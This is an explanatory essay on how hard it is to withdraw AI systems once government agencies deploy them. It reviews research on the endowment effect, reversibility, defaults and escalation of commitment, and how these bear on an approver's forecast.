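# How reversible AI deployment decisions are, and why the people who approve them may misjudge it

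## What it means for an AI deployment to be reversible

An AI deployment is reversible to the extent that the organisation using it can stop and still do its work, without more expense or disruption than it can bear. The approver is the person or body that authorises an AI system's use, its connection to other systems or its authority to act. Withdrawal means ending the use of AI for a task and returning the task to people or to an older system. An approver who takes withdrawal for granted will more readily permit a doubtful deployment, so a mistake about reversibility can change what gets approved.

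Suppose the director of a benefits agency must decide whether an AI system may sort incoming claims. The system would read each application, send simple ones to a fast queue and pass doubtful ones to experienced staff. When someone worries about errors, a colleague answers that the agency can always switch the system off. Nevada's unemployment agency uses a similar system. According to StateScoop's *Nevada is using AI to prescreen unemployment claims*, an AI tool prescreens claims and two senior analysts make the final decision on each one. The state's chief information officer credits the tool with speeding up approvals 30-fold. That speedup is a strong reason to deploy the tool, but it is also a rough measure of how much work would return to staff if Nevada stopped using it, particularly if the agency had by then adjusted its workforce to the faster process.

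Businesses know the colleague's argument as the two-way door. Amazon's shareholder letter for 2024 describes a two-way door decision as one that a company can reverse with few consequences, so staff can make it quickly and locally. One-way door decisions need a slower process. Amazon considers the vast majority of its decisions two-way, and the advice is sensible when the label is right. But approvers apply the label on the day of approval, when staff still know the old procedure and nothing else relies on the new one. An agency that could return to manual sorting in the first month may be unable to in the third year, even though no one decided to give up that option.

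### Tools, integration and delegated authority

How reversible a deployment is depends largely on what the director has approved. The most limited kind of system is a tool that shows a caseworker a suggested priority and leaves the decision to her. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) describes its Automated Decision Support, which gathers evidence for benefit claims, as this kind of tool. In its inventory of AI uses, the VA writes that the software "is not intended to replace trained claims processors" (quoted in GovExec 2026). Removing such a tool slows the work but leaves the procedure in place.

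Integration connects the AI's output to other systems. The agency's case-management software might take its queue from the AI, send letters based on that queue and set staff rosters from the predicted volume. Switching off the AI would then stop the letters and rosters too, and somebody has to know that they depend on it.

Delegation gives the system authority to make decisions, such as awarding simple claims that no person has looked at. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines it as a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability in addition to the division of work. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI agents, also treats delegation as an operational decision rather than tool use. It requires teams to record every delegation in a registry and to be able to hand the work back to a person "without friction or stigma". The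 framework's stated reason is that organisations under productivity pressure ratchet delegation upward. This is plausible, but the framework's rules aren't evidence of how often it happens.

*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) uses a number, φ, between 0 and 1 to express where a system falls between advice and authority. φ is the fraction of the system's decisions that may change the state of things without substantive reversal from outside. It is near 0 for a system that only advises and near 1 for one that commits actions directly. Two analysts who examine every claim keep φ low. If they start approving whatever the system gives them, their review is no longer substantive and φ rises, even though nobody has amended the deployment's approval.

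Suppliers can also move a deployment along this range by adding AI to products that a government already owns. StateTech's *State and Local Security Leaders Share How They Handle Vendor AI Use* (2026) quotes Maine's chief information security officer, Charles Rote, telling a panel that integrators were pulling in AI features "even faster than ever before". Georgia's contracts now require vendors to disclose whether and how they use AI. Without such a clause, the director of the benefits agency may approve a search function that becomes a sorting system two updates later.

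### Four questions inside one word

The word "reversible" combines four separate questions, and a yes to one does not answer the others. They are whether anyone has the legal power to stop the system, whether anyone can technically turn it off, whether the work can continue without it, and whether anyone will choose to stop it.

The legal power to stop an AI system is often vaguer than it looks. Nextgov's commentary *The government is buying AI faster than it is assigning authority* (2026) argues that principles such as fairness and transparency leave open who exactly may pause, override or suspend a system when conditions change. The White House budget office, OMB, partly answered this question for US federal agencies in an April 2025 memorandum, which told them to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use of AI that failed to meet minimum risk practices. A use is "high-impact" if the system's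 output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. The memorandum also lets an agency's chief AI officer waive a requirement if meeting it would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must certify each waiver again every year and may revoke it at any time. But a waiver becomes easier to justify as an agency's operations depend more on a system, so the power to stop the system can weaken in practice even if the rule doesn't change.

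Turning off a system that an agency runs itself is mostly an engineering task. *Statement 41*, part of a government standard for AI systems from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, lists the steps: disable the dedicated computing resources, wipe the servers and storage, and end the cloud services. Turning off AI in software bought from a supplier is less straightforward. David Resler of GovRAMP, which works on cloud security for state and local governments, said on a panel covered by StateTech that turning AI off is not binary. Some products have a single switch, while others let an administrator disable the AI for one agency and leave it running for another, or adjust it according to the data it may access.

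Whether the work can go on depends on fallback capacity, meaning the staff, skills and systems that can do the task if the AI is off. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 40* requires an analysis of how decommissioning would affect an agency's operations, including any alternative it would need to keep the service running. The answer to this question can differ greatly from the answers to the first two, as it does at the VA. FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* reports that a VA official told a congressional hearing in July 2026 that a trained employee decides every disability claim, so people formally remain in charge. But 80% of some 600,000 pending claims were stuck at the evidence-gathering stage, where the department's AI does its work, and Representative Nikki Budzinski said that the VA had cut 2,700 claims examiners since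 January 2025. Switching off the software would return that work to the remaining staff. Budzinski also complained that the automated tools often produce wrong information and slow the examiners down. If she is right, withdrawal would disrupt the VA's work less than the backlog suggests.

In *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of research on who controls AI, Tran (2026) uses two imaginary hospitals to distinguish authority from fallback. In the first, an oversight committee can order that a system be suspended, but the hospital has no safe way to provide the service without it. In the second, switching to another system is technically easy, but no responsible body is required to consider evidence that something is wrong. The first hospital needs staff and a rehearsed procedure. More staff would not help the second, which needs someone with a duty to respond to such evidence.

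All four questions concern the deployment as a whole. Tomašev and colleagues use "reversibility" more narrowly, for the degree to which the effects of a single task can be undone. Drafting an email is reversible in this sense, but sending it is not. A deployment can be hard to reverse even when its individual tasks are easy to undo, and the opposite can also be true. Anyone can discard a letter that an AI has drafted, yet an office that has drafted letters this way for years may struggle to write them unaided. Conversely, an agency might need only an afternoon to shut down a system that has wrongly refused benefits, but the claimants will still have missed their rent.

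### Withdrawal and substitution

Organisations that plan for exit often plan for substitution, in which one AI system or supplier replaces another and the task stays with AI. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) uses the term "replaceability" for both swapping one model for another and running in a degraded fallback mode. Swapping models requires outputs in a common format, so that downstream systems do not depend on one provider's peculiarities, while a fallback mode requires a procedure for when no model is available.

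Even substitution can be hard. According to Tran, leaving a cloud provider may involve rewriting applications for a different interface, moving large datasets, replacing identity and monitoring services, rebuilding custom-trained models and retraining staff. Exit cost, by contrast, is everything an organisation must spend, lose or rebuild to withdraw. For the benefits agency, that would mean hiring and training claims sorters, restoring the manual forms and working through the backlog that builds up in the meantime. Competition between suppliers makes substitution cheaper but may leave exit cost unchanged. Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that the Library of Congress's director of digital strategy called AI "more like a utility than a capital investment" at a government technology summit in October 2026. The comparison also illustrates the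 difference between substitution and exit, because a household that changes its electricity supplier still depends on electricity.

A clause that lets an agency end its contract is weak evidence that the deployment is reversible. Tran ranks termination rights and lists of alternative vendors below a tested migration, a funded continuity plan and retained expertise. He adds that keeping such options open costs money and may reduce efficiency in the short term. An approver can reasonably decide that some of them are not worth keeping.

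### Whether anyone will choose to stop

An official may have the power, the switch and the staff, and still carry on. Several concepts from psychology and economics describe why.

A *sunk cost* is money, time or effort already spent that no later choice can recover. Someone who sits through a dull film because the ticket was expensive is basing her decision on a sunk cost, since the money is gone whether she stays or leaves. AP (2026) reports that the same Nevada agency is introducing an AI tool for benefit appeals for a total of $2.6 million. Whatever part of that the state has already spent should not affect whether it keeps the tool.

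*Escalation of commitment* means continuing or adding to a failing course of action because of an earlier investment in it or responsibility for it. For example, a driver might pay for a new engine because she has just paid for a new gearbox, and she is more likely to do so if she chose the car against her family's advice.

*Status quo bias* is preferring an option because it is already in place. For example, a commuter may keep taking his old route after a quicker one opens, though a newcomer would choose the quicker one. A *default* is what happens if nobody makes a choice, as when a magazine subscription renews until the reader cancels it. An approver can change the default because it is part of the arrangement, not a person's bias. An *end date*, also called a sunset, makes permission lapse unless someone renews it. A *stop condition* is a measurable result, fixed before deployment, that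 triggers a pause or withdrawal.

The *endowment effect* is people's tendency to demand more to give something up than they would have paid to get it. For example, a man who would not have paid £50 for his armchair in a shop refuses to sell it for £50 once he owns it. Caseworkers who were lukewarm about a sorting tool before it arrived might likewise want a lot in return for giving it up.

Other terms describe what happens to organisations over time. *Path dependence* means that earlier steps make some later steps easier and others harder. A family buys a house far from town, then a second car, then settles the children in the village school, and each choice makes moving back harder. Path dependence can lead to *lock-in*, where a system stays in use although a better option exists, because leaving is expensive or difficult or because of inertia. People stay with a bank that pays poor interest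 because their salary and every bill go through the account. *Policy persistence* is how much adopting a policy now changes the chance that it is in force years later. If one town narrowly votes for a parking charge and a similar town narrowly rejects it, persistence is the difference in how likely they are to have the charge twenty years later.

An agency makes a sound decision when it keeps a mediocre AI system because retraining 200 people would cost more than the improvement is worth. A careful approver should count such exit costs, because the agency has yet to incur them, and ignore sunk costs. Outsiders will find it hard to tell this agency from one whose director keeps a system to avoid admitting an error.

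### Two claims that need different evidence

One of the two claims behind the suspicion that approvers misjudge reversibility is that withdrawal gets harder after deployment. To test it, a researcher would measure exit costs at approval and again later, ideally against a similar office that never deployed the system. The comparison matters because fallback capacity also shrinks for reasons unrelated to AI. Will reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager at the US Department of Agriculture, told the October summit that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable", since "we just don't have the resources anymore". In his account, the cuts came first and led to the reliance on AI. In such a case, a simple before-and-after study would wrongly attribute the loss of staff to the software.

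Dependence on AI also doesn't have to keep growing. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises scenarios in which societies slide irreversibly into reliance on AI, arguing that they include the feedback that reinforces dependence but omit the conflict and organised resistance that would slow or reverse it. He is writing about whole societies, but an agency also faces unions, courts and angry claimants, and any of them may force a withdrawal that its managers would not have chosen.

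The other claim is that approvers fail to foresee how hard withdrawal will be. No number of hard withdrawals can establish this, because an approver may expect lock-in and accept it for the gains. Rojas seems well aware that the people are gone, and he proposes limiting what AI agents may do and monitoring them continuously. Showing a failure of foresight requires comparing what approvers expected at the time with what happened later. Research on escalation and status quo bias supplies only part of that evidence. It can show that people hold on to what they have, but an approver who expects to hold on can plan for it. Most of this research also studied individuals in settings without AI, while an agency decides through committees, budgets and contracts, which may weaken a bias or entrench it.

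The two claims call for different remedies. If withdrawal gets harder and approvers know it, the remedy is to make withdrawal easier. If they don't know it, the director of the benefits agency also needs a better estimate of how hard withdrawal would be before she signs.

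## Predicting how attached people will become to a new system

Part of that estimate is a prediction of how badly caseworkers and managers will want to keep the sorting tool once they have had it for a year. The director has to make this prediction before anyone in the agency has used the tool. Psychologists put volunteers in a similar position when they show them a coffee mug and ask how much each of them would sell it for if it were theirs.

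### Pricing a mug before owning it

In *A Bias in the Prediction of Tastes*, Loewenstein and Adler (1995) tested whether people can foresee the endowment effect in themselves. They showed a university mug to 27 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon and 42 adults taking evening finance classes at the University of Pittsburgh. About half of each class filled in a form asking them to imagine owning the mug and say whether they would keep it or trade it for each of 40 amounts of money, from 25 cents to $10. Then everyone received a mug and filled in a similar form, knowing that one of their answers would be carried out.

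The Carnegie Mellon students predicted that they would sell the mug for $3.73 on average, but minutes later they asked for $5.40. In Pittsburgh the prediction was $3.27 and the actual price $4.56. Classmates who had made no prediction asked for even more, $6.46 at Carnegie Mellon and $4.98 in Pittsburgh, though the difference was too small to rule out chance. Writing down a low figure first may have held down the predictors' later prices.

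Nobody in this experiment had a reason to predict carefully, so Loewenstein and Adler ran another with 106 students in executive education classes at Northwestern University. They told half the students that a coin toss would decide who got a mug, and asked them before the toss to set a selling price that would be binding if they won. The average price was $4.16. For the other half, they tossed the coins first. Winners, who now had a mug, asked for $5.96 on average. Losers chose between a mug and various sums of cash, and their choices implied an average value of $4.05.

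These prices give a measure of how much of the effect people foresaw. Let *s* be the owners' selling price, *c* the value that people without a mug put on it, and *s′* the selling price that people predict for themselves. The prediction bias is then

β = (*s* − *s′*) / (*s* − *c*)

The bias is 0 if people predict their own selling price perfectly and 1 if they ignore the effect of ownership. Here it is 1.80 / 1.91, or 0.94, so the executive students foresaw about 6% of the effect. After the toss, the experimenters asked the 34 winners who had made predictions whether they wanted to change their price. Seventeen wanted to raise it and three wanted to lower it, which made the new average $4.69. Even if that was their true selling price, the bias was still 0.84.

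Most adults have owned and lost many things, yet they haven't learned to predict how attached they will become to what they own. Loewenstein and Adler suggest a reason, based on an unpublished experiment by Kahneman and Loewenstein. People who had just received an object didn't rank it higher relative to other objects than they had before, but they became reluctant to give it up when asked to exchange it. If attachment appears only when people face losing something, owners seldom have a chance to notice it. People also tend to misremember their earlier opinions as matching their present ones. Loewenstein and Adler conclude that people "make choices with an unrealistic sense of their reversibility".

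If the same holds at the benefits agency, a staff survey six months after deployment might find caseworkers indifferent to the sorting tool, and later surveys might find the same until the director proposes removing it.

### Judging people who already own it

The director won't be using the tool, so she mostly has to predict other people's attachment. Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein (2000), in *Egocentric Empathy Gaps Between Owners and Buyers*, studied this kind of prediction in five experiments with Cornell undergraduates. In the first, 31 students who had just received a travel mug asked an average of $5.40 for it, while 30 students without one would pay an average of $1.56. Each group thought the other's price was closer to its own than it really was. Owners guessed that buyers would pay $2.93, and buyers guessed that owners would accept $4.06.

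The next experiment, with 43 students, offered half of them $2 for a guess within 50 cents of the true average. The money made no significant difference. Owners asked $6.37 and buyers expected them to ask $4.39.

Learning about the endowment effect didn't help either. In the first experiment, 28 of the students had covered it in their lectures and reading, including the mug study the experiment was modelled on. Their guesses were off by $1.54 on average, against $1.17 for students who hadn't covered it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Van Boven and colleagues didn't check how much the students remembered, so this is weak evidence, but it gives little reason to think a briefing on the endowment effect would correct an approver's forecast.

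Misjudging what owners will accept can be expensive. In the third experiment, 26 students each acted as a buyer's agent with $10 to spend and made one offer to one of 26 owners. If the owner accepted, the agent kept the change. Offers averaged $4.92 and owners wanted $6.83 on average, so only 19% of offers succeeded. The agents earned an average of 75 cents, compared with the $2.15 they would have averaged if they had known the owners' prices and offered $6.50.

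The fourth experiment repeated the game with 42 students and asked those whose deals had failed to explain why. They rated the other person's greed a more likely explanation (5.34 on a seven-point scale) than the effect of owning or not owning a mug (4.17). A director whose caseworkers object to the withdrawal of a tool could similarly blame laziness or self-interest when some of their reluctance comes from having had the tool.

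The gap narrowed when agents owned a mug themselves. In the fifth experiment, 29 of 54 students received their own mug before acting as agents for someone else. They offered $6.24, compared with $5.36 from agents without a mug, largely because they had a better idea of what they would have asked as sellers. But this kind of learning doesn't carry over well to other products. In related work that Van Boven and colleagues describe, agents made offers to five owners in turn and saw each owner's price afterwards. By the fifth round they were offering nearly enough, but when trading moved to a new product, their offers fell back to where they had started. A manager who once struggled to retire a payroll system may likewise have learned something about payroll systems but little about whatever her agency buys next.

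The participants did expect ownership to raise the price people wanted, but they underestimated by how much. Buyers who would pay $1.56 themselves expected owners to want $4.06. An approver who made the same error would expect some reluctance to give up the tool but plan for too little of it.

### Whether the price measures attachment

All these experiments infer attachment from a price. *The Endowment Effect and Beliefs About the Market* (Achtypi, Ashby and colleagues, 2020) offers another explanation for the gap between sellers' and buyers' prices. Sellers ask for roughly what they think the object costs in shops because they don't want to sell it too cheaply. Buyers usually had no particular wish for a mug, so they will buy one only at a bargain price. On this account, both groups are behaving sensibly, and owning the object doesn't change how much they value it.

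To test this, they gave some volunteers at the University of Warwick a water bottle and asked everyone what such bottles cost and how good this one was. In the second of their three experiments, which had usable data from 90 participants, owners and non-owners both put the bottle's shop price at a median of £5 and rated its quality similarly. Yet owners asked nearly twice what non-owners would pay. Owners would accept a price higher than what they believed about 21% of water bottles cost, while non-owners would pay no more than a price that exceeded about 5% of them.

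Achtypi and colleagues also gathered 13 earlier studies in which both buyers and sellers had seen the shop price. In all 13, sellers' valuations tended to be closer to that price than buyers' were. The researchers acknowledge that this could be because shop prices are higher than most people's valuations, so the higher valuation will also be closer to the shop price. They also describe an experiment by Weaver and Frederick that is harder to explain this way. Raising the price tag on some candy from $1.49 to $4.00 raised the average selling price from $1.58 to $2.88, but the buying price only from $1.20 to $1.54.

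The objection applies more to some of the mug experiments than to others. The buyers in Van Boven and colleagues' first two experiments were spending their own money, so a taste for bargains could explain much of the gap. The people without mugs in Loewenstein and Adler's second experiment were choosing between a free mug and free cash, so they had no purchase price to keep low. In both cases people still mispredicted the price that owners, or they themselves as owners, would ask, and the objection only puts the reason in doubt.

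The reason behind owners' prices matters a good deal for an AI deployment, because caseworkers can't sell their sorting tool and have no shop price in mind. If owners' prices mostly follow the market, the mug experiments are little help in predicting whether an agency will cling to its software. They are more relevant if owning a thing makes people reluctant to lose it. Caseworkers may also resist withdrawal because a year's use has taught them what the tool does well, which is a good reason that neither explanation covers. The director can use this research as grounds for doubting her own forecast, but not to predict how large the attachment will be.

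### Holding the choice open

People also mispredict how the chance to change their minds will affect them. In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) taught 64 Harvard students to develop photographs. Each student took 12 pictures, made large prints of two and had to give one of them up. The experimenter told some students they could swap the prints during the next few days and told the others the choice was final. Some students then predicted how much they would prefer the print they had kept, while others reported their preference a few days later.

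The students who made predictions expected the chance to swap to have no effect on their feelings, but it did. Among the 25 students whose actual feelings Gilbert and Ebert analysed, those whose choice was final grew fonder of the print they had kept, relative to the one they had given up, than those who could still swap. A gap remained about 11 days after the darkroom session, when swaps were no longer allowed, though the statistical evidence for it was marginal by then. Only one student asked to swap, and Gilbert and Ebert left her out of the analysis.

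The students with a final choice knew that it was final when they made it, so they may have chosen more carefully. A second study, with 60 students, ruled out that explanation. Each student ranked nine art posters and then picked one of the two they had ranked third and fourth to take home. The experimenter told them only afterwards whether they could exchange it during the next month. Within 15 minutes, students with a final choice had moved their poster up the ranking by about 0.7 of a place on average, while students who could exchange theirs had not moved it. Gilbert and Ebert described the two versions of this study to other people, and most said they would rather take part in the one that allowed an exchange.

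They attribute this to people looking for the good in what they can't change and continuing to look for faults in what they might still return. Each of their groups had fewer than 20 people, but others have found the same pattern. The review *Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility* (2016) describes earlier research as showing "unequivocally" that reversible decisions bring less satisfaction and more regret.

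In the study closest to office life, *Decision Reversibility and Satisfaction* (2022), Li, Ye and colleagues asked 130 graduate students of human resource management to hire an IT manager for a fictional company from three real CVs. Satisfaction with the choice fell among the 64 who could revise it, and these students also spent more time imagining that another candidate would have been better. Three of the 64 changed their choice. *Reversibility* (Ang, Liu and Davvetas, 2020) adds that the chance to reverse a choice lowers satisfaction more when people choose on quality than when they choose on taste. An agency presumably chooses a claims-sorting tool on quality.

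An approver probably thinks of an exit option as a harmless extra, as the photography students did, and overlooks how it affects people's opinion of what they have. Staff may rate a tool lower if they are told it is provisional than if they are told it is permanent. If so, the approver shouldn't compare satisfaction scores from a trial in one office with scores from a permanent deployment in another.

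Keeping a choice open may also reduce attachment, which should make it easier for staff to review the tool honestly. Applying this to institutions is an inference, because nobody in these studies was running a service, and a provisional AI system can still accumulate contracts, habits and connections to other software in a way that a poster can't. Weaker attachment also didn't produce many reversals. Only one photography student and three of the 64 recruiters used the option to change their choice. An agency that keeps its choice open would still need something to prompt it to review that choice.

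### The dispute over defaults

If permission to use the sorting tool runs until someone ends it, continuing is the default, and people tend to stay with defaults. An approver who doesn't foresee this could make the deployment harder to end by how she words the approval.

Zlatev, Daniels and colleagues (2017), in *Default neglect in attempts at social influence*, argued that people often don't foresee how defaults influence others' choices. They asked each participant to steer another person towards a target option by deciding whether to present it as the default. Making it the default was the helpful choice, but only 50.8% did so, about what chance would produce, across 11 samples and 2,844 people, including managers, students of law, business and medicine, and other US adults. According to Stanford GSB's *The Power of Doing Nothing* (2018), 90.1% of the members of a society for decision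 research who answered a survey had expected people to use defaults. The same article reports that business executives never did much better than chance, while BloombergQuint's *Don't Underrate the Power of the Default Option* (2017) reports that they did "a bit better" than others, though still well short of what they should have done.

Two groups of critics blamed the task. In *How Well Do People Recognize, Learn, and Apply Default Nudges*, Sun, Jung and Nelson (2018) kept the game's format but changed its subject to three well-known examples from research on defaults: retirement saving, light bulbs and donation. Between 63% and 69% of participants now chose the helpful default.

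They also reanalysed a 20-round version of the original game. Zlatev and colleagues had concluded from it that people don't learn to use defaults even with feedback, because the average stayed near chance. But participants were learning from the results they saw, and the default won more often for some than for others. Each extra time a participant saw the default win in the first 19 rounds multiplied the odds of her using it in the last round by about 1.3.

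Zlatev, Daniels and colleagues (2018), in *Reply to Jung et al*, objected that the new games tested beliefs about defaults rather than the act of setting one. McKenzie, Leong and Sher (2020), in *Default sensitivity in attempts at social influence*, therefore had participants set defaults directly. In one task, a student texted a friend the name of a restaurant for lunch and offered to switch. In another, students decided the order in which a university would automatically enrol people in two courses.

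McKenzie and colleagues also found a flaw in one of the original tasks. Participants imagined advising a new employee who could have a job with higher pay or one with more holiday. To make the higher-paid job the default, they had to select a text describing the advantage and drawback of the *other* job. Someone who wanted to promote the higher-paid job might well choose the text about that job instead, and the experimenters would then record that she had picked the wrong default. McKenzie and colleagues reran the original task along with a simpler version in which participants only chose which job to assign automatically. In another experiment, they kept the complicated format and varied only whether the text described the new job or the current one.

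| Source | Task | Chose the helpful default |
|---|---|---|
| Zlatev and colleagues | Original games, 11 samples (2,844 people) | 50.8% |
| Sun and colleagues | Retirement saving | 63.8% |
| Sun and colleagues | Light bulbs | 63.2% |
| Sun and colleagues | Donation | 68.8% |
| McKenzie and colleagues | Restaurant message (146 students) | 87.7% |
| McKenzie and colleagues | Course order (167 students) | 77.8% |
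| McKenzie and colleagues | Two jobs, original task (259 students) | 38.6% |
| McKenzie and colleagues | Two jobs, plain version (265 students) | 61.5% |
| McKenzie and colleagues | Two jobs, text describes the new job (391 students) | 44.2% |
| McKenzie and colleagues | Two jobs, text describes the current job (388 students) | 57.2% |

The critics have the stronger case. When the task is clear, most people know which choice a default encourages, and the scores may understate how many do. Of the 37 students who got the course order "wrong", 30 gave reasons showing that they had followed a preference other than the one the experimenters assigned them. In earlier research that McKenzie and colleagues cite, 86% of participants expected more employees to join a pension plan if enrolment was automatic.

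The evidence supports a narrower version of the original claim. The director may not ask herself whether a permission with no end date is likely to continue, though she would probably say it is if someone asked her directly. Stanford GSB reports that people gave sensible answers when researchers prompted them with a specific reason for sticking with a default, such as laziness, but rarely thought of such reasons on their own. These experiments also don't show whether people can judge how strong a default will be, a question that McKenzie and colleagues leave open. Every participant was trying to influence someone else, whereas the director would be setting a default for her own agency, and perhaps for a successor she has never met.

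### Asking organisations that already have one

All of these studies looked at individuals, most of them students deciding about small objects. Loewenstein and Adler's executive students were the most like approvers, but they were pricing mugs for themselves, and Li and colleagues' recruiters worked alone for a fictional company. No participant in any of the studies forecast how attached an organisation would become to a system after a year of using it. It is plausible that approvers underestimate institutional attachment, but these experiments don't establish that. They better support the more modest claim that people who don't yet have something are poor at predicting how easily they could give it up.

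Instead of relying on her own forecast, an approver can use reports from organisations that have had a similar system for a year or more. None of these researchers tested this with AI, and the case for it is indirect. Owning a mug improved the predictions of Van Boven and colleagues' agents, while lectures and money had not. The director can't own the system in advance, but she can talk to people who already have a similar one. Since the agents' learning didn't carry over to a new product, she should look for a system that does the same kind of task, has as many connections to other software and has as much authority to make decisions. It needn't use the same AI model, which the supplier may well replace within the year.

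If attachment shows mainly under the threat of loss, she will learn more by asking what happened the last time the system went down, or the last time someone proposed ending it, than by asking how much people value it. Because people misremember their earlier opinions, she should also ask to see the business case or staff survey from the time of approval and compare it with what people say now. Since owners overestimate what a thing is worth to people who don't have it, she should give more weight to what these organisations did than to whether they recommend the system. A supplier's list of satisfied customers will leave out the ones that quit, so she should call at least one organisation that stopped using the system or tried to.

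The director might ask Nevada's unemployment agency, if its prescreening tool has been running long enough, and two or three others. She would then write their answers into the approval document in place of her own estimate. If three out of four agencies tell her that staff resisted a one-week shutdown, she should plan for the same resistance, even if her own caseworkers seem indifferent now.

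## Judging how far past commitment will bias later reviews

The director who approved the sorting tool may well be the person who later has to decide whether to keep it. If the tool has done badly, dropping it means admitting that she made a mistake. Psychologists have studied people in this position for fifty years, often with variations on an experiment that Barry Staw published in 1976 as *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*.

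### Staw's two decisions

Staw asked 240 undergraduates at the University of Illinois to make investment decisions for an imaginary company in decline. Some students chose whether the consumer products division or the industrial products division would receive $10 million of research money, while others read that another financial officer had already chosen. Everyone then saw five more years of results. Some learned that the funded division had returned to profit while the other sank further, and the rest learned the opposite. Each student then split $20 million between the two divisions in any proportion. Staw measured commitment by how much of this money went to the division that had received the first $10 million.

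*Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports that students who had made the first choice and seen it fail put 64.8% of the new money, or about $13 million, into the same division. Students whose first choice had succeeded put in 46.0%, or about $9.2 million.

Staw explained this as self-justification. Someone who moves the money elsewhere concedes that her first choice was wrong. If she invests more in the same division, she can go on believing in her judgment, and the division may yet recover and prove her right. If this explanation is correct, being responsible for the original choice should increase further investment mainly when that choice has failed, because only then does the person need to defend it. Staw found this interaction between responsibility and failure.

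Conlon and Parks (1987), in *Information Requests in the Context of Escalation*, looked for signs of self-justification in the information people request. They gave 72 MBA students a computer version of Staw's case and let them request files about either the first decision or the next one. In Armstrong and colleagues' summary, students who had suffered a loss were more concerned with explaining it than successful students were with explaining their success.

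### Repeating the experiment

The closest replication in English is *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025). This preregistered study used Staw's materials and analysed the answers of 400 people recruited online. The table shows the average amount of the $20 million that went to the division that had received the first investment.

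| | Chose the division themselves | Inherited the choice |
|---|---|---|
| After good results | $11.49 million | $9.02 million |
| After bad results | $8.41 million | $6.99 million |

People gave more money to a division they had chosen themselves. The difference was 0.41 standard deviations (*d*), which is usually considered small to medium. But they gave less after bad results than after good ones (*d* = 0.53), the reverse of what Staw found. The interaction between choice and results didn't appear either. People who had made the choice themselves gave $2.47 million more after good results and $1.42 million more after bad ones, so the effect of choosing was, if anything, weaker when the choice had failed.

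The bottom row is most like the director's position. People whose own choice had failed gave it less than the $10 million it would have received in an even split, but more than people who had inherited the failure did. The $1.42 million gap between these groups is roughly 0.3 standard deviations, and Dhanda and colleagues don't include it among the differences between individual groups that their data clearly supported. The evidence that responsibility has an effect comes from the two rows together.

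*Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021) found even less of an effect. Its 365 Polish-speaking participants gave similar amounts of money whether or not they had made the first choice, and gave more to the division that was doing well. The study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.26 standard deviations. Unlike Staw's original, it didn't ask people who made the first choice to briefly justify it. That may matter, because approvers usually have to justify their decisions in writing, which makes Staw's version closer to their situation. *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications, lists this study as a failed replication and one other, from 2022, as mixed.

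Doubts about Staw's result predate these replications. Singer and Singer (1986) repeated only the condition in which he had found the most escalation, and their participants put less than half the money back into the failing division. Armstrong and colleagues adapted Staw's case materials, changing the subject from research to advertising or product design. They made seven comparisons with 365 business students, all of whom had made the first choice. In five, students gave slightly less after bad results. The two exceptions came from advertising cases with quarterly instead of annual figures, and chance could explain them.

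The next table shows the average share of the $20 million that people gave to a division they had chosen themselves.

| Source | Version | After bad results | After good results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staw | Research money, 119 students | 65% | 46% |
| Singer and Singer | Research money, 96 people | 46% | Not tested |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Advertising or product design, 365 students | 54% | 55% |
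| Dhanda and colleagues | Research money, online participants | 42% | 57% |

Only the students in Staw's own study clearly invested more after failure. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996) offers some support for his finding. In its test with 257 undergraduates, responsibility and bad results both contributed to escalation, though neither was necessary for it. Still, the direct replications are strong evidence against the idea that failure by itself makes people invest more.

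Armstrong and colleagues also point out that Staw's case has no right answer. It gives past sales and earnings but not what another dollar would earn in either division. Someone might sensibly back the recovering division, spread the money because the future is uncertain, or favor the struggling division because it needs the money more. In their last experiment, 78 of 127 students said they wanted more information. A person who gives $13 million to the failing division may be biased, but the experiment can't show that her choice is wrong.

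### Responsibility, liking and real money

People who choose a division presumably like it better than the alternative, while people who inherit a choice may not. Preference could therefore explain the effect that Staw attributed to responsibility. If responsibility causes the bias, the benefits agency can avoid it by choosing a reviewer who had no part in approving the tool, but if preference causes it, an uninvolved reviewer who has always liked the tool could be as biased as the director.

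Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer (2023), in *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions*, separated the two causes with a card game for real money. In their second experiment, 49 people at a German university played 150 rounds of simplified poker against a computer. They could see both players' hands and three of the five shared cards. Players started each round with 150 points, and paying 50 revealed the fourth shared card. They could then quit and keep the remaining 100 points, or pay them to play to the end. If they played on, they received 300 points for a win and nothing for a loss.

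Unlike Staw's case, this game has a right answer. If *p* is the probability of losing, then on average

value of quitting = 100

value of continuing = 300 × (1 − *p*)

Apart from rare ties, continuing is the better bet when *p* is below 2/3, and quitting is better otherwise. The 50 points already spent don't affect this.

In some rounds, participants decided whether to make the first payment. In others, a computer adviser decided for them, either at random or by following the odds. Before the game, participants also said whether they would back each hand. At the same probability of losing, they continued more often with hands they had started themselves than with hands started by the adviser that followed the odds. This remained true after Doerflinger and colleagues controlled for the stated preferences, which had a separate effect. Because those preferences were recorded only as yes or no,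 some of the apparent effect of responsibility could still come from hands that participants liked a great deal.

In their first experiment, with 51 people, responsibility made more difference when the hand was likely to lose, which resembled Staw's interaction. But almost everyone continued with good hands, so responsibility could make little difference there, and the pattern didn't recur in the second experiment.

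The players also often quit hands that were worth playing, and responsibility made this mistake less likely. A director who stands by her own decision may therefore protect a good system from people who would abandon it too early.

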